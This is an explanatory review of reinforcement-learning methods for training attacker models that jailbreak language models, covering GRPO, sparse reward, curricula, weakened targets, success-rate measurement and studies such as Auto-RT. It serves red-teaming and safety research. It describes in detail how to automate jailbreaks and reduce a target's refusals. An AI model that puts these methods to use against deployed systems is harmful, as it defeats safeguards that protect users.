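# Training attacker models by reinforcement learning to jailbreak language models: imitation, warm-up and curricula

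## How an attacker model learns from reward

Developers can test the safety of a language model by using reinforcement learning to train a second model, the attacker, to write requests that make the first model break its rules. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making weapons. This safety training is incomplete, and a model that refuses a plain request may answer it when a user rewords it or sets it inside fiction. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should have refused. Developers search for jailbreaks so that they can repair the model before other people find them. This is one form of red teaming, a term borrowed from exercises in which one side plays the enemy.

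Many people still do this work by hand. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe manual red teaming as slow, costly and hard to repeat often or on a large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, an account of OpenAI's own attacker, add that human testers produce only small collections of attacks, so a model trained on them learns to resist those particular patterns but remains vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. OpenAI uses its attacker both to measure a new model's robustness and to produce attacks for that model to train on. Wallace and colleagues do not claim that it replaces human testers, who may think of whole classes of attack that it never tries.

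### One training step

The basic set-up has three models. The attacker writes attacks, and the target responds to them. The judge, a language model or a smaller classifier, checks whether each response is harmful and answers the request.

A training step begins when the developer draws a harmful request, x, from a list. The attacker receives x with an instruction to find a wording that will work, and writes an attack prompt, y. The target receives only y, as if an ordinary user had typed it, and produces an answer, z. The judge then scores z, and this score is the reward. It is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, though some judges grade on a scale. An algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that prompts with a high reward become more likely and prompts with a low reward less likely. The process then repeats with the next request.

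The judge has to check the answer against the original request x. Otherwise the attacker could earn reward by eliciting different harmful text that is easier to get. In the simplest version, only the attacker changes. For example, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) update neither the target nor the judge in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. The attack is a single message, although some 2026 attackers spread theirs over a conversation.

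In this loop, the attacker writes an attack, receives a score, and has to improve from that score alone, without ever seeing a correct answer. Learning this way lets it find attacks that no human has written down, but also causes most of the problems described below.

### What the training maximises

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, the fullest account of training such an attacker in stages, write the aim as a quantity to maximise:

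E[ R(x, y, z) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π gives the probability that the attacker writes a given text when it receives x, and R is the reward. E is the average over the requests on the list, the attacker's prompts for them and the target's answers. Because the objective is an average, a single brilliant prompt adds little, and the attacker scores well only when its typical prompt works.

The rest of the formula is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π₀, which is usually a frozen copy of the attacker from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the attacker has moved. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the attacker and its probability under the reference model, taken over texts the attacker now writes. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. The coefficient β sets the weight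 of the penalty. With β at 0.04, the value Guo and colleagues use in their last stage, a prompt that is a thousand times as likely under the attacker as under the reference model adds 0.04 × ln 1000, or about 0.28, to the penalty.

Without such a penalty, an attacker can write the same text over and over. Burzyński and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient for a single harmful request, with three training runs per setting. When they removed the penalty, two of the three runs collapsed until the attacker's output had almost no randomness. When they raised the coefficient to 2, four times their default of 0.5, two of the three runs failed before reaching the original target, because the attacker could not move far enough from its starting point. Settings between 0 and 1 gave similar scores. Three runs per setting on one request is weak evidence, and the workable range depends on the set-up,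 since Guo and colleagues trained successfully at less than a tenth of the 0.5 default.

### Learning from a group of attempts

The objective leaves open how to change the weights. A reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself, since it might reflect a clever prompt or merely an easy request, so the algorithm needs some idea of what reward to expect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. It has the model produce several outputs for the same input and compares them with one another. Each output i receives an advantage:

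Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output gets the same advantage. The algorithm then raises the tokens' probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far a single round of updates can shift any token's probability.

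Guo and colleagues use groups of six prompts. Suppose the attacker writes six prompts for one request and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 1/6 (about 0.167) and a standard deviation of √5/6 (about 0.373). The successful prompt has an advantage of (1 − 0.167)/0.373, or about +2.24, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.167)/0.373, or about −0.45. The six advantages add up to zero, so the push towards the success equals the combined push away from the five failures.

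For rewards that take only two values, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give a short form of the same calculation. In a group with n⁺ successes and n⁻ failures, each success has an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺) and each failure −√(n⁺/n⁻). The table applies this to groups of six. Its last two columns show how often each kind of group occurs if every prompt has a 1% or a 30% chance of success.

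| Successes in six | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Frequency at 1% | Frequency at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 94.1% | 11.8% |
| 1 | +2.24 | −0.45 | 5.7% | 30.3% |
| 2 | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0.1% | 32.4% |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.00 | under 0.1% | 18.5% |
| 4 | +0.71 | −1.41 | under 0.1% | 6.0% |
| 5 | +0.45 | −2.24 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 0 | – | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

### Sparse reward

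The top row of the table shows the method's central problem. If the target refuses all six prompts, every reward is zero, so the mean and standard deviation are too, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group's rewards have no influence on the attacker. Six near misses therefore have the same effect as six hopeless attempts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO in other tasks, notes that the KL penalty still applies, so a group of refusals can only pull the attacker back towards the reference model.

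Against a well-defended target, most groups contain no successful prompt. If one prompt in a hundred succeeds, a group of six has a 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, chance of containing at least one success. The attacker therefore has to write about a hundred prompts, and the target and judge have to process them all, for each group the attacker can learn from. If one prompt in a thousand succeeds, it takes about a thousand prompts. A reward that is zero for almost every attempt is called sparse.

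Bigger groups help up to a point. With 64 prompts per group, a 1% success rate produces at least one success in 47% of groups, but a 0.1% rate does so in only 6%. Real targets can be harder than that. For their most difficult test cases, Burzyński and colleagues chose requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had no success in thousands of attempts.

A judge that gives partial credit can also help, because two failed attempts may then receive different scores. However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a group with scores of 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 produces practically the same advantages as one with a full success in place of the 0.05. Small differences in the judge's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as large ones, even when they are meaningless.

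The judge's mistakes cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues show that in multiple-choice questions GRPO gives a lucky guess the same large weight as correct reasoning. They did not study attackers, but the formula is the same, and a refusal that the judge wrongly marks as harmful is like a lucky guess. If 1% of prompts succeed and the judge mistakenly passes 1% of the failures, about half of the apparent successes are false. A false success still gets a weight of +2.24 when it is the only apparent success in its group.

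### Refusal and repetition

The attacker may also refuse to write attacks, a problem that has little to do with the target's strength. Developers usually build the attacker from an ordinary language model that has had safety training. Burzyński and colleagues often saw refusals when they trained an attacker for a single request directly against the original target, and the attacker then learned nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a subtler version in models that reason before they answer, which often identify the task as adversarial and censor their output. The KL penalty worsens the problem because it keeps the attacker close to a reference model that also refuses.

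Removing a model's refusals does not automatically make it a good attacker, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found when they tried several models without safety restrictions in that role. Guo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing knowledge, because a general-purpose model has had little exposure to how jailbreaks work and random variation is unlikely to supply that knowledge.

The remaining problem begins once the attacker succeeds. GRPO makes the successful prompt more likely, so the next group contains more prompts like it. These succeed too, and soon all six prompts in a group are variants of one trick. A reward of 1 or 0 does not discourage this repetition. The attacker becomes much less useful as a result, because a developer wants to find many weaknesses, and a model trained on copies of one attack learns to resist only that attack.

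Several groups have observed this tendency. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers in their early experiments with a single opposing model often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw variety shrink over training with GRPO, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. However, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. The same study also tried rewarding the attacker directly for variety. Some runs gained both variety and success on unfamiliar requests, while others became unstable and ended with very poor attackers.

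### Imitation, cold start, warm-up and curriculum

The staged method tries to deal with these difficulties by changing what the attacker practises, and in what order.

Imitation learning is supervised training on examples of the desired behaviour, in this case known jailbreaks. The developer shows the attacker a harmful request and a prompt that someone has already used for such a request, and training makes the attacker more likely to write that prompt. Sparse reward cannot arise because this training uses no target or judge. The limitation is that imitation alone teaches the attacker what others have already found.

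A cold start is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of data. In the staged method, the cold start consists of imitation learning and is meant to address the attacker's refusals and lack of knowledge. Afterwards, the attacker accepts the task and has a set of approaches to vary. Burzyński and colleagues, among others, call this step a warm start. Their version is a light round of fine-tuning that only stops the attacker from refusing.

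Warm-up is a first stage of reinforcement learning in which the reward doesn't depend on success against the target. The attacker is rewarded for keeping to the request and, to discourage repetition, for writing prompts that differ from the others in their group. This also avoids the row of zeros, because the six prompts in a group nearly always differ in how closely they follow the request or how much they resemble one another, so the standard deviation of their rewards is above zero.

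A curriculum orders training from easy to hard. Bengio and colleagues named the idea in machine learning in 2009. One way to make an attacker's task easier is to start with a weakened target, a copy altered to refuse less often, and bring in stronger copies as training goes on. The table shows why this should help with sparse reward. If a weakened target complies with 30% of prompts, 88% of groups contain both successes and failures, compared with about 6% when the rate is 1%.

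GRPO already has a mild selection effect of this kind. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a natural curriculum because prompts that always succeed or always fail drop out of the calculation, leaving only those at the edge of the model's ability. But this effect cannot create easier prompts, so if the target refuses everything on the list, the whole list drops out.

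The stages' roles overlap. A cold start that improves the attacker's first attempts also raises its success rate, which makes the reward less sparse. Experiments are needed to measure how much each stage contributes.

### Counting successes

Nearly all such experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. ASR@N allows N attempts per request and counts the request as a success if at least one attempt works. An attacker that gets one attempt at each of 200 requests and succeeds on 40 has an ASR@1 of 20%.

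The attack success rate (ASR) can depend greatly on the number of attempts. If every request has the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, ASR@N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A 20% chance per attempt then gives an ASR of 67% with five attempts and 99% with twenty. If instead a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, ASR@1 and ASR@20 are both 20%. Converting between ASR@1 and ASR@20 therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies across requests.

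Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in practice. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. The success rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with randomness, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small chance.

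Chouldechova and colleagues also examine a published comparison in which a new attack scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The higher score counted the best of 392 answers per request, while the lower counted only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed 98% of the time if given 392 tries. In another test, they sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each with highly random sampling, and scored 0.83. An earlier study, which used a different judge, reported 0.88 on that model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. A high ASR@50 may therefore be due more to the 50 attempts than to the attack.

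Limits on attempts vary even within one paper. Guo and colleagues allow five attempts when measuring how quickly an attack succeeds, and twenty when measuring how much extra attempts help.

The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same answers from two models under an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human reader counted 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, but these labels came from one person and are only a reference point. One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more vulnerable, although only the second judge's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rate also depended on the cutoff.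 One set of scores from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of a judge's errors in a formula. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly passes. They give an example with two targets that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two targets, and measures 46% for one and 60% for the other. False positives also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of refusals, and its errors are independent, a target that never gives a harmful answer still shows an ASR@20 of 18%.

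Large differences measured with the same judge and the same limit are more reliable. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, a method that suppresses refusal inside the model scored higher than the appended string under all eight judges, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge.

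## Attackers trained by reward from 2022 to January 2025

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to find questions that drew offensive replies from another. Most later work on attackers trained by reinforcement learning builds on this paper. The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. The chatbot had a hand-written prompt describing how it should behave, but it had not been trained to refuse requests. The attacker, a second copy of Gopher, wrote questions to open a conversation rather than rewording a given harmful request, and any offensive reply counted as a success. The questions were therefore not jailbreaks in the strict sense, but the attacker's training already combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

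### Imitation of the attacker's own successes

Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions from an untrained attacker and put them to the chatbot. The judge, a smaller Gopher model fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive. They then trained the supervised attacker to imitate the 18,444 successful questions. Because the untrained attacker had generated these questions, imitation needed no attacks written by people, although the judge depended on human data. They trained on the questions only once, to limit the loss of variety. With the supervised attacker, the share of offensive replies rose to 8.7%.

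Reinforcement learning then started from the supervised attacker, so the imitation was an early example of a cold start. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. An estimate of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, 0.9 gives 2.30 and 0.99 gives 4.61. A question that raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward about tenfold, even though the judge still classifies the reply as inoffensive. Sparse reward was therefore less of a problem than with a verdict of 1 or 0.

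A KL penalty kept the attacker close to the supervised model. Perez and colleagues trained three versions, giving the penalty a weight of α and the reward-driven part of the training a weight of 1 − α. The table compares them with the other methods. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a question shares with the other questions, so a high score means the questions are repetitive.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
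|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Untrained attacker shown successful questions | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised attacker | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

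Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the penalty's weight relative to the reward by about a third. With this change, the attacker's success tripled and its questions became much less varied. At the lowest α, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often led to offensive answers.

An untrained attacker succeeded almost as often as one trained by reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty. Perez and colleagues gave a version of Gopher with 7 billion weights a few successful questions as examples, strongly favouring those that had drawn the most offensive replies. Its success rate was 13.4% and its Self-BLEU was only 33.7, but 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the trained attacker. Reinforcement learning was clearly more successful only at the settings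 that gave up most of the variety. The comparison includes no reinforcement learning run that started from the untrained model, so it is unclear how much the supervised stage contributed to the 42.3%.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, attributed the repetition to the training objective, in which neither the reward nor the KL penalty encourages new attacks. A larger penalty adds variety only by keeping the attacker close to the reference model, which may be bad at attacking. In their tests, no penalty weight produced both high success and high variety.

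They therefore added two kinds of reward. An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for being unpredictable. Novelty rewards compare each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written during training, both by shared word sequences and by meaning. The meaning comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to sentences so that similar sentences get similar numbers. Repeating a prompt brings a smaller reward each time, which encourages the attacker to try different ones.

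Novelty rewards push an attacker to discover new prompts, which randomness alone cannot do. An attacker that picks at random among ten known prompts is hard to predict but discovers nothing. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus slightly increased the variety of meaning and left the overlap in wording unchanged. The novelty rewards improved variety more, and all the terms together improved it most. Sampling the attacker's text more randomly also helped, but much less than combining the terms.

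The attacker in these experiments was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million weights. Against a target that only continued a text, it succeeded about as often as an attacker trained on the plain reward, and its prompts were more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it succeeded more often and its prompts were again more varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts were harder to find against these two models, so exploration helped.

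They also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model that had produced none on an existing set of test prompts. However, their examples make this figure hard to interpret. In one, the model wrongly told a user that children cannot do anything for their parents, and the toxicity classifier scored the reply 85%. In another, it denied that college football was a real activity, which scored 51%. These replies are odd and unhelpful, but hardly harmful. An attacker that explores widely will also find more of the classifier's mistakes, and a novelty reward encourages it to find different ones.

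### Sampling in proportion to reward

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight for a novelty reward, relative to the reward for success, may depend on the model and the task. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found this balance hard to get right in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. In their experiments, attackers trained with novelty rewards either still repeated themselves or wrote varied prompts that failed.

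Their alternative changes the aim of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacker with the highest average reward, which can be one that always writes the single best prompt. Lee and colleagues instead used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(x) = R(x) / Z

Here x is a prompt, R(x) is its reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute this sum, so training fits an estimate of Z along with the attacker's weights. It minimises the squared difference between log(Z · p(x)) and log R(x), which is zero for every prompt exactly when the formula holds.

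The reward multiplies two factors. The first is the judge's toxicity score for the target's replies, raised to the power 1/β. The second is the prompt's probability under the original language model, raised to the power 1/γ, which favours natural text. Suppose only two prompts exist, equally natural, with toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With β at 1, the attacker should write the first prompt 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ratio becomes (0.9/0.6)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the attacker should write the first prompt more than 98% of the time. An attacker that maximised the reward would always write the first prompt.

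The example also shows how strongly β affects what the attacker writes. If β is too small, the attacker concentrates on quirks of the toxicity classifier, and if γ is too small, the attacker writes natural but harmless text. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with almost the same toxicity score. The logarithm of the naturalness factor was −26 for one prompt and −83 and −88 for the others, so the attacker would get much less reward for writing those two.

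To make the result less sensitive to these settings, Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They kept every prompt generated during reinforcement learning that passed a minimum for both toxicity and naturalness, then trained the original language model to imitate the whole collection, giving each prompt equal weight regardless of its reward. This stage took under 5% of the total training time. Perez and colleagues had also trained the attacker to imitate its own output, but they did so before reinforcement learning, to prepare the attacker for it.

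Lee and colleagues report that their attacker produced more varied and effective prompts than other trained attackers did against five targets, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the prompts also worked on models not used in training. A target trained to refuse the prompts resisted attackers built by other reinforcement learning methods, which suggests that the prompts covered much of what those attackers could find.

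### Goals and rewards written by a model

The attackers described so far could choose their own subject, so they could earn reward from whatever the target handled worst. The OpenAI system in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead collects a large number of goals first, then trains an attacker to achieve whichever one it is given.

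A language model writes the goals, either from a few examples or by converting requests from an existing data set. The goals need to be varied but do not have to work as attacks, so they are easy to produce. For each goal, the model also writes a criterion for success. A judge then answers yes or no to whether the target's answer meets that criterion, and the success reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". For harmful content, this probability counts for half of the success reward, and the other half comes from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. A further term rewards the attacker for staying close to an example attack for the goal, so that its prompts for different goals don't converge during training.

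Separate criteria made it possible to train attackers for indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page, divert a model from what its user wanted. The hidden instruction may be harmless, for example to answer in another language, so a general toxicity classifier cannot detect whether the attack succeeded.

Even with varied goals, Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker learned only a few tactics and applied them to every subject. They therefore used multi-step reinforcement learning, in which the attacker makes a series of attempts at the same goal. It is given its earlier attempts each time and earns reward for succeeding and for differing from them. Difference is measured mainly by style and tactics, because prompts about different subjects can look varied while relying on the same trick. Beutel and colleagues report that, for both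 prompt injection and harmful requests, the attacks had a high success rate and were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

### A trained agent that guides a search

*When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) presents RLbreaker, which treats jailbreaking as a search for prompts and uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to guide it. Earlier search methods often used genetic algorithms, which randomly change a collection of prompts and keep the most successful ones. RLbreaker's agent makes the search less random.

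Chen and colleagues report that RLbreaker succeeded much more often than existing attacks on six language models and withstood three defences. An agent trained on one model could also guide attacks on others. Training makes RLbreaker better at searching, whereas it makes the attackers above, such as that of Perez and colleagues, better at writing prompts directly. Lee and colleagues point out that the usual search methods must run again for every new request, while a trained attacker can write a new prompt with little computation.

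### Auto-RT's two-part attacker

*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, January 2025) addressed both sparse reward and repetition. Its attacker consists of two language models. One writes a strategy, a general instruction for rewording requests, and the other applies it to a particular harmful request. Both are copies of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, but only the strategy writer is trained, using PPO.

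A developer learns more from a strategy that works on many requests than from a single successful prompt. Such strategies are also harder to find, because they are rarer than successful prompts and resemble one another less, so finding one does little to help find the next.

The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection. Liu and colleagues used half for training and half for testing, on 16 open models. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, served as the judge.

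#### Early termination

Auto-RT requires each attempt to use a strategy that differs from earlier ones and to ask for the same thing as the original request. The usual approach adds such requirements to the reward as weighted terms, which works badly when the target refuses nearly everything. The reward for harmful answers then stays at zero, and only the scores for novelty and for keeping to the request change between attempts. Training improves those scores, and the attacker gradually stops attacking.

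Early termination enforces the requirements with two checks before the target sees the prompt. The system compares the strategy with earlier ones, and a language model judges whether the reworded request has kept its meaning. If either check fails, the attempt ends and the attacker receives a fixed penalty. If both succeed, the attacker's reward depends only on how harmful the target's answers are. Novelty therefore only helps the attacker avoid a penalty, whereas the method of Hong and colleagues rewards novelty itself. Ending attempts early also avoids running the target and the judge on prompts that would be useless even if they succeeded.

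This design has a basis in theory. If the penalty is severe enough, the best attacker under early termination is also the best one under the original requirements, though training is not guaranteed to find it.

#### A reward of 0, 1 or 2

Early termination alone doesn't make successes more frequent. For this, Auto-RT sends each prompt both to the real target and to a weakened copy, and adds the two verdicts:

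- 0 if the weakened target gives a safe answer
- 1 if only the weakened target gives a harmful answer
- 2 if both give harmful answers

The weakened copy complies more often, so more of the attacker's attempts earn a reward. The attacker can first learn which prompts jailbreak the weakened copy, and then which of those also jailbreak the real target.

The scheme assumes that any prompt that jailbreaks the real target also jailbreaks the weakened one, which Liu and colleagues found to be true in most cases. They set the reward to 0 whenever the weakened target gives a safe answer, so the attacker gets no reward for a prompt that jailbreaks only the real target.

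A more serious danger is that the extra reward changes which attacker is best. A strategy that always breaks the weakened target and never the real one would earn an average reward of 1, while a strategy that breaks both in 40% of attempts and neither in the rest would earn 0.8. Training would therefore favor the useless strategy. Potential-based shaping can add intermediate rewards without changing the best solution, but Auto-RT's reward does not have the required form. Auto-RT's success therefore depends on choosing a suitable weakened target. A target too close to the original leaves the reward sparse, and one that is too weak rewards prompts with little evidence that they would break the original.

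#### The first inverse rate

To choose a copy, Liu and colleagues make a series of them, each with more harmful training data than the last, and give them all the same attack prompts. In an orderly series, once a copy gives a harmful answer to a prompt, every later copy does too. An inversion occurs when a copy gives a harmful answer but some later copy gives a safe one. The first copy for which this happens is the prompt's first inverse. A copy's first inverse rate is the share of prompts for which it is the first inverse.

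The following made-up example has 20 prompts and four copies, with 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one.

| Number of prompts | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | First inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | copy 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | copy 3 |

Copies 1 to 4 give harmful answers to 0, 9, 13 and 15 of the prompts, so the series becomes weaker overall. The first inverse rate is 0% for copy 1, 5% for copy 2 and 25% for copy 3. Copy 4 has none because no weaker copy follows it. The rule is to take the last copy before the rate rises sharply, which here is copy 2.

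Liu and colleagues interpret a sharp rise as a sign that the harmful data has damaged the model's general ability to generate text, so its weaknesses no longer reflect those of the original. They tested the rule on six targets with six copies each. The selected copy produced the best attacker every time, and weaker copies brought no further improvement. Someone still has to decide what counts as a sharp rise.

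Auto-RT uses the chosen copy throughout training, alongside the real target. Unlike in a curriculum, the task does not get harder as the attacker improves. Jailbreak-R1 later used several weakened targets, ordered from weakest to strongest, and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* made such a sequence its central idea.

### What each technique contributed

The ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, covered all 16 targets. The table lists success rates from the January 2025 version for six of them, with averages calculated from the full results.

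| Target | Plain reinforcement learning | Early termination only | Weakened target only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.15% | 7.38% | 25.30% | 48.15% |
| Vicuna-13B | 17.80% | 22.92% | 35.20% | 55.35% |
| Vicuna-7B | 31.95% | 36.54% | 40.50% | 56.40% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.50% | 0.62% | 8.20% | 13.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.55% | 15.00% | 14.60% | 15.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.85% | 44.80% | 44.70% | 44.80% |
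| Average of 16 | 21.75% | 24.67% | 29.18% | 38.38% |

Llama 2 7B shows the effect of sparse reward most clearly. Plain reinforcement learning almost never succeeded against it, early termination hardly changed this, and the weakened target raised success to 8.20%. On average, early termination alone added about 3 percentage points and the weakened target alone about 7, but together they added almost 17. A plausible reason is that the weakened target gives the attacker many more successes to learn from, while early termination stops it from collecting the same success repeatedly.

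But the full system gained less than half a percentage point on Llama 3 8B and nothing on Gemma 2 9B. Plain reinforcement learning already succeeded often against Gemma 2 9B, so sparse reward was probably not the main obstacle there. This explanation fits Llama 3 8B less well, since the success rate against it stayed near 15% under every method. On four of the 16 targets, including these two, the full system and early termination alone have identical scores to two decimal places, which would be an unlikely coincidence for separate training runs. Liu and colleagues do not comment on the match.

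These percentages are not comparable with an ordinary ASR@1 because each is an average over the 100 best strategies from a much larger sample of up to 9,000. As Liu and colleagues define the measure, they pick these strategies by their success on the test requests themselves, which would make the figures somewhat too high. The comparison between versions of Auto-RT is more reliable because this selection affects all of them.

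The later version of *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference. It calls early termination "dynamic strategy pruning" and reports an improvement in success of "up to 16.63%". In the January 2025 results, however, 16.63 percentage points is the average gain over plain reinforcement learning. The largest gain, on Gemma 2 2B, was 42 points.

### Variety and the imitation baseline

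Liu and colleagues also compared Auto-RT with an attacker trained only by imitation. They prompted the untrained attacker with examples, collected about 3,000 successful strategies, and fine-tuned it on them. Its success rate averaged 23.3% across the 16 targets, compared with 21.8% for plain reinforcement learning, and it was ahead of plain reinforcement learning on 11 of them. On Mistral 7B it beat the full Auto-RT system, by 54.88% to 52.65%, although that model answered almost half the harmful requests without any attack. The untrained attacker prompted with examples averaged 21.3%, so plain reinforcement learning did about as well on average as the two methods that used no reinforcement learning.

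Imitation did much worse on variety. Liu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning an attacker's strategies were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The imitating attacker's strategies scored between 0.82 and 0.94, and were the least varied of any method on all 16 targets. Plain reinforcement learning scored between 0.50 and 0.64, and Auto-RT between 0.45 and 0.59. On two larger models, whose weights Liu and colleagues treated as inaccessible, the untrained attacker with examples produced the least varied strategies.

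Using the weakened target without early termination made strategies more alike than plain reinforcement learning did on 11 of the 16 targets, and less alike on three. Liu and colleagues write that both techniques helped variety, but their figures support this only for early termination. More frequent rewards help an attacker find a strategy that works, but also give it more opportunity to settle on that strategy. A method that uses weakened targets therefore needs a separate way to discourage repetition.

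In a second test of variety, Liu and colleagues defended each target against the strategies an attacker had found, then let the attacker try again. On Vicuna-7B, the imitating attacker's success rate fell the most, from 36.90% to 5.24%, because it relied on one kind of strategy, which the target now resisted. The rate for plain reinforcement learning fell from 31.95% to 20.10%, and Auto-RT's fell from 56.40% to 46.80%.

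Some results of this test are puzzling, however, because attacks succeeded more often after the defence was added. With early termination alone, success on Vicuna-13B rose from 22.92% to 54.45%. Auto-RT's success on R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist attacks, rose from 12.45% to 41.78%. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise on R2D2 to flaws in that model's defence, which would not explain the rise on Vicuna-13B. These increases suggest that the defence was not the only difference between the two attacks.

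Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group, argue in *STAR* that most red-teaming methods still tend to produce prompts with similar meanings, though they make this claim in support of their own alternative.

### Larger targets and human attacks

Training a weakened copy requires access to the target's weights, which outsiders do not have for many commercial models. Liu and colleagues therefore made the two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, refuse less often by putting examples in their context, without changing their weights. Success rose from 4.99% with plain reinforcement learning to 14.88% on Llama 3 70B, and from 4.53% to 14.47% on Qwen 2.5 72B. Both are open models used as substitutes for closed ones, so the result does not establish that the approach works on a commercial system with additional filters.

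Attacks based on human work were still competitive with Auto-RT. AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from hand-written jailbreaks, had an average success rate of 55.23% across the 16 targets, compared with 38.38% for Auto-RT, though AutoDAN's attacks were very similar to one another. A fixed set of jailbreak templates that people had shared online reached 37.35%, and its attacks were less similar to one another than Auto-RT's (similarity scores of 0.36 and 0.52). After the targets received a defence against the first attacks, Auto-RT's success rate stayed at 38.19%, while AutoDAN's fell to 17.88% and the templates' to 13.15%.

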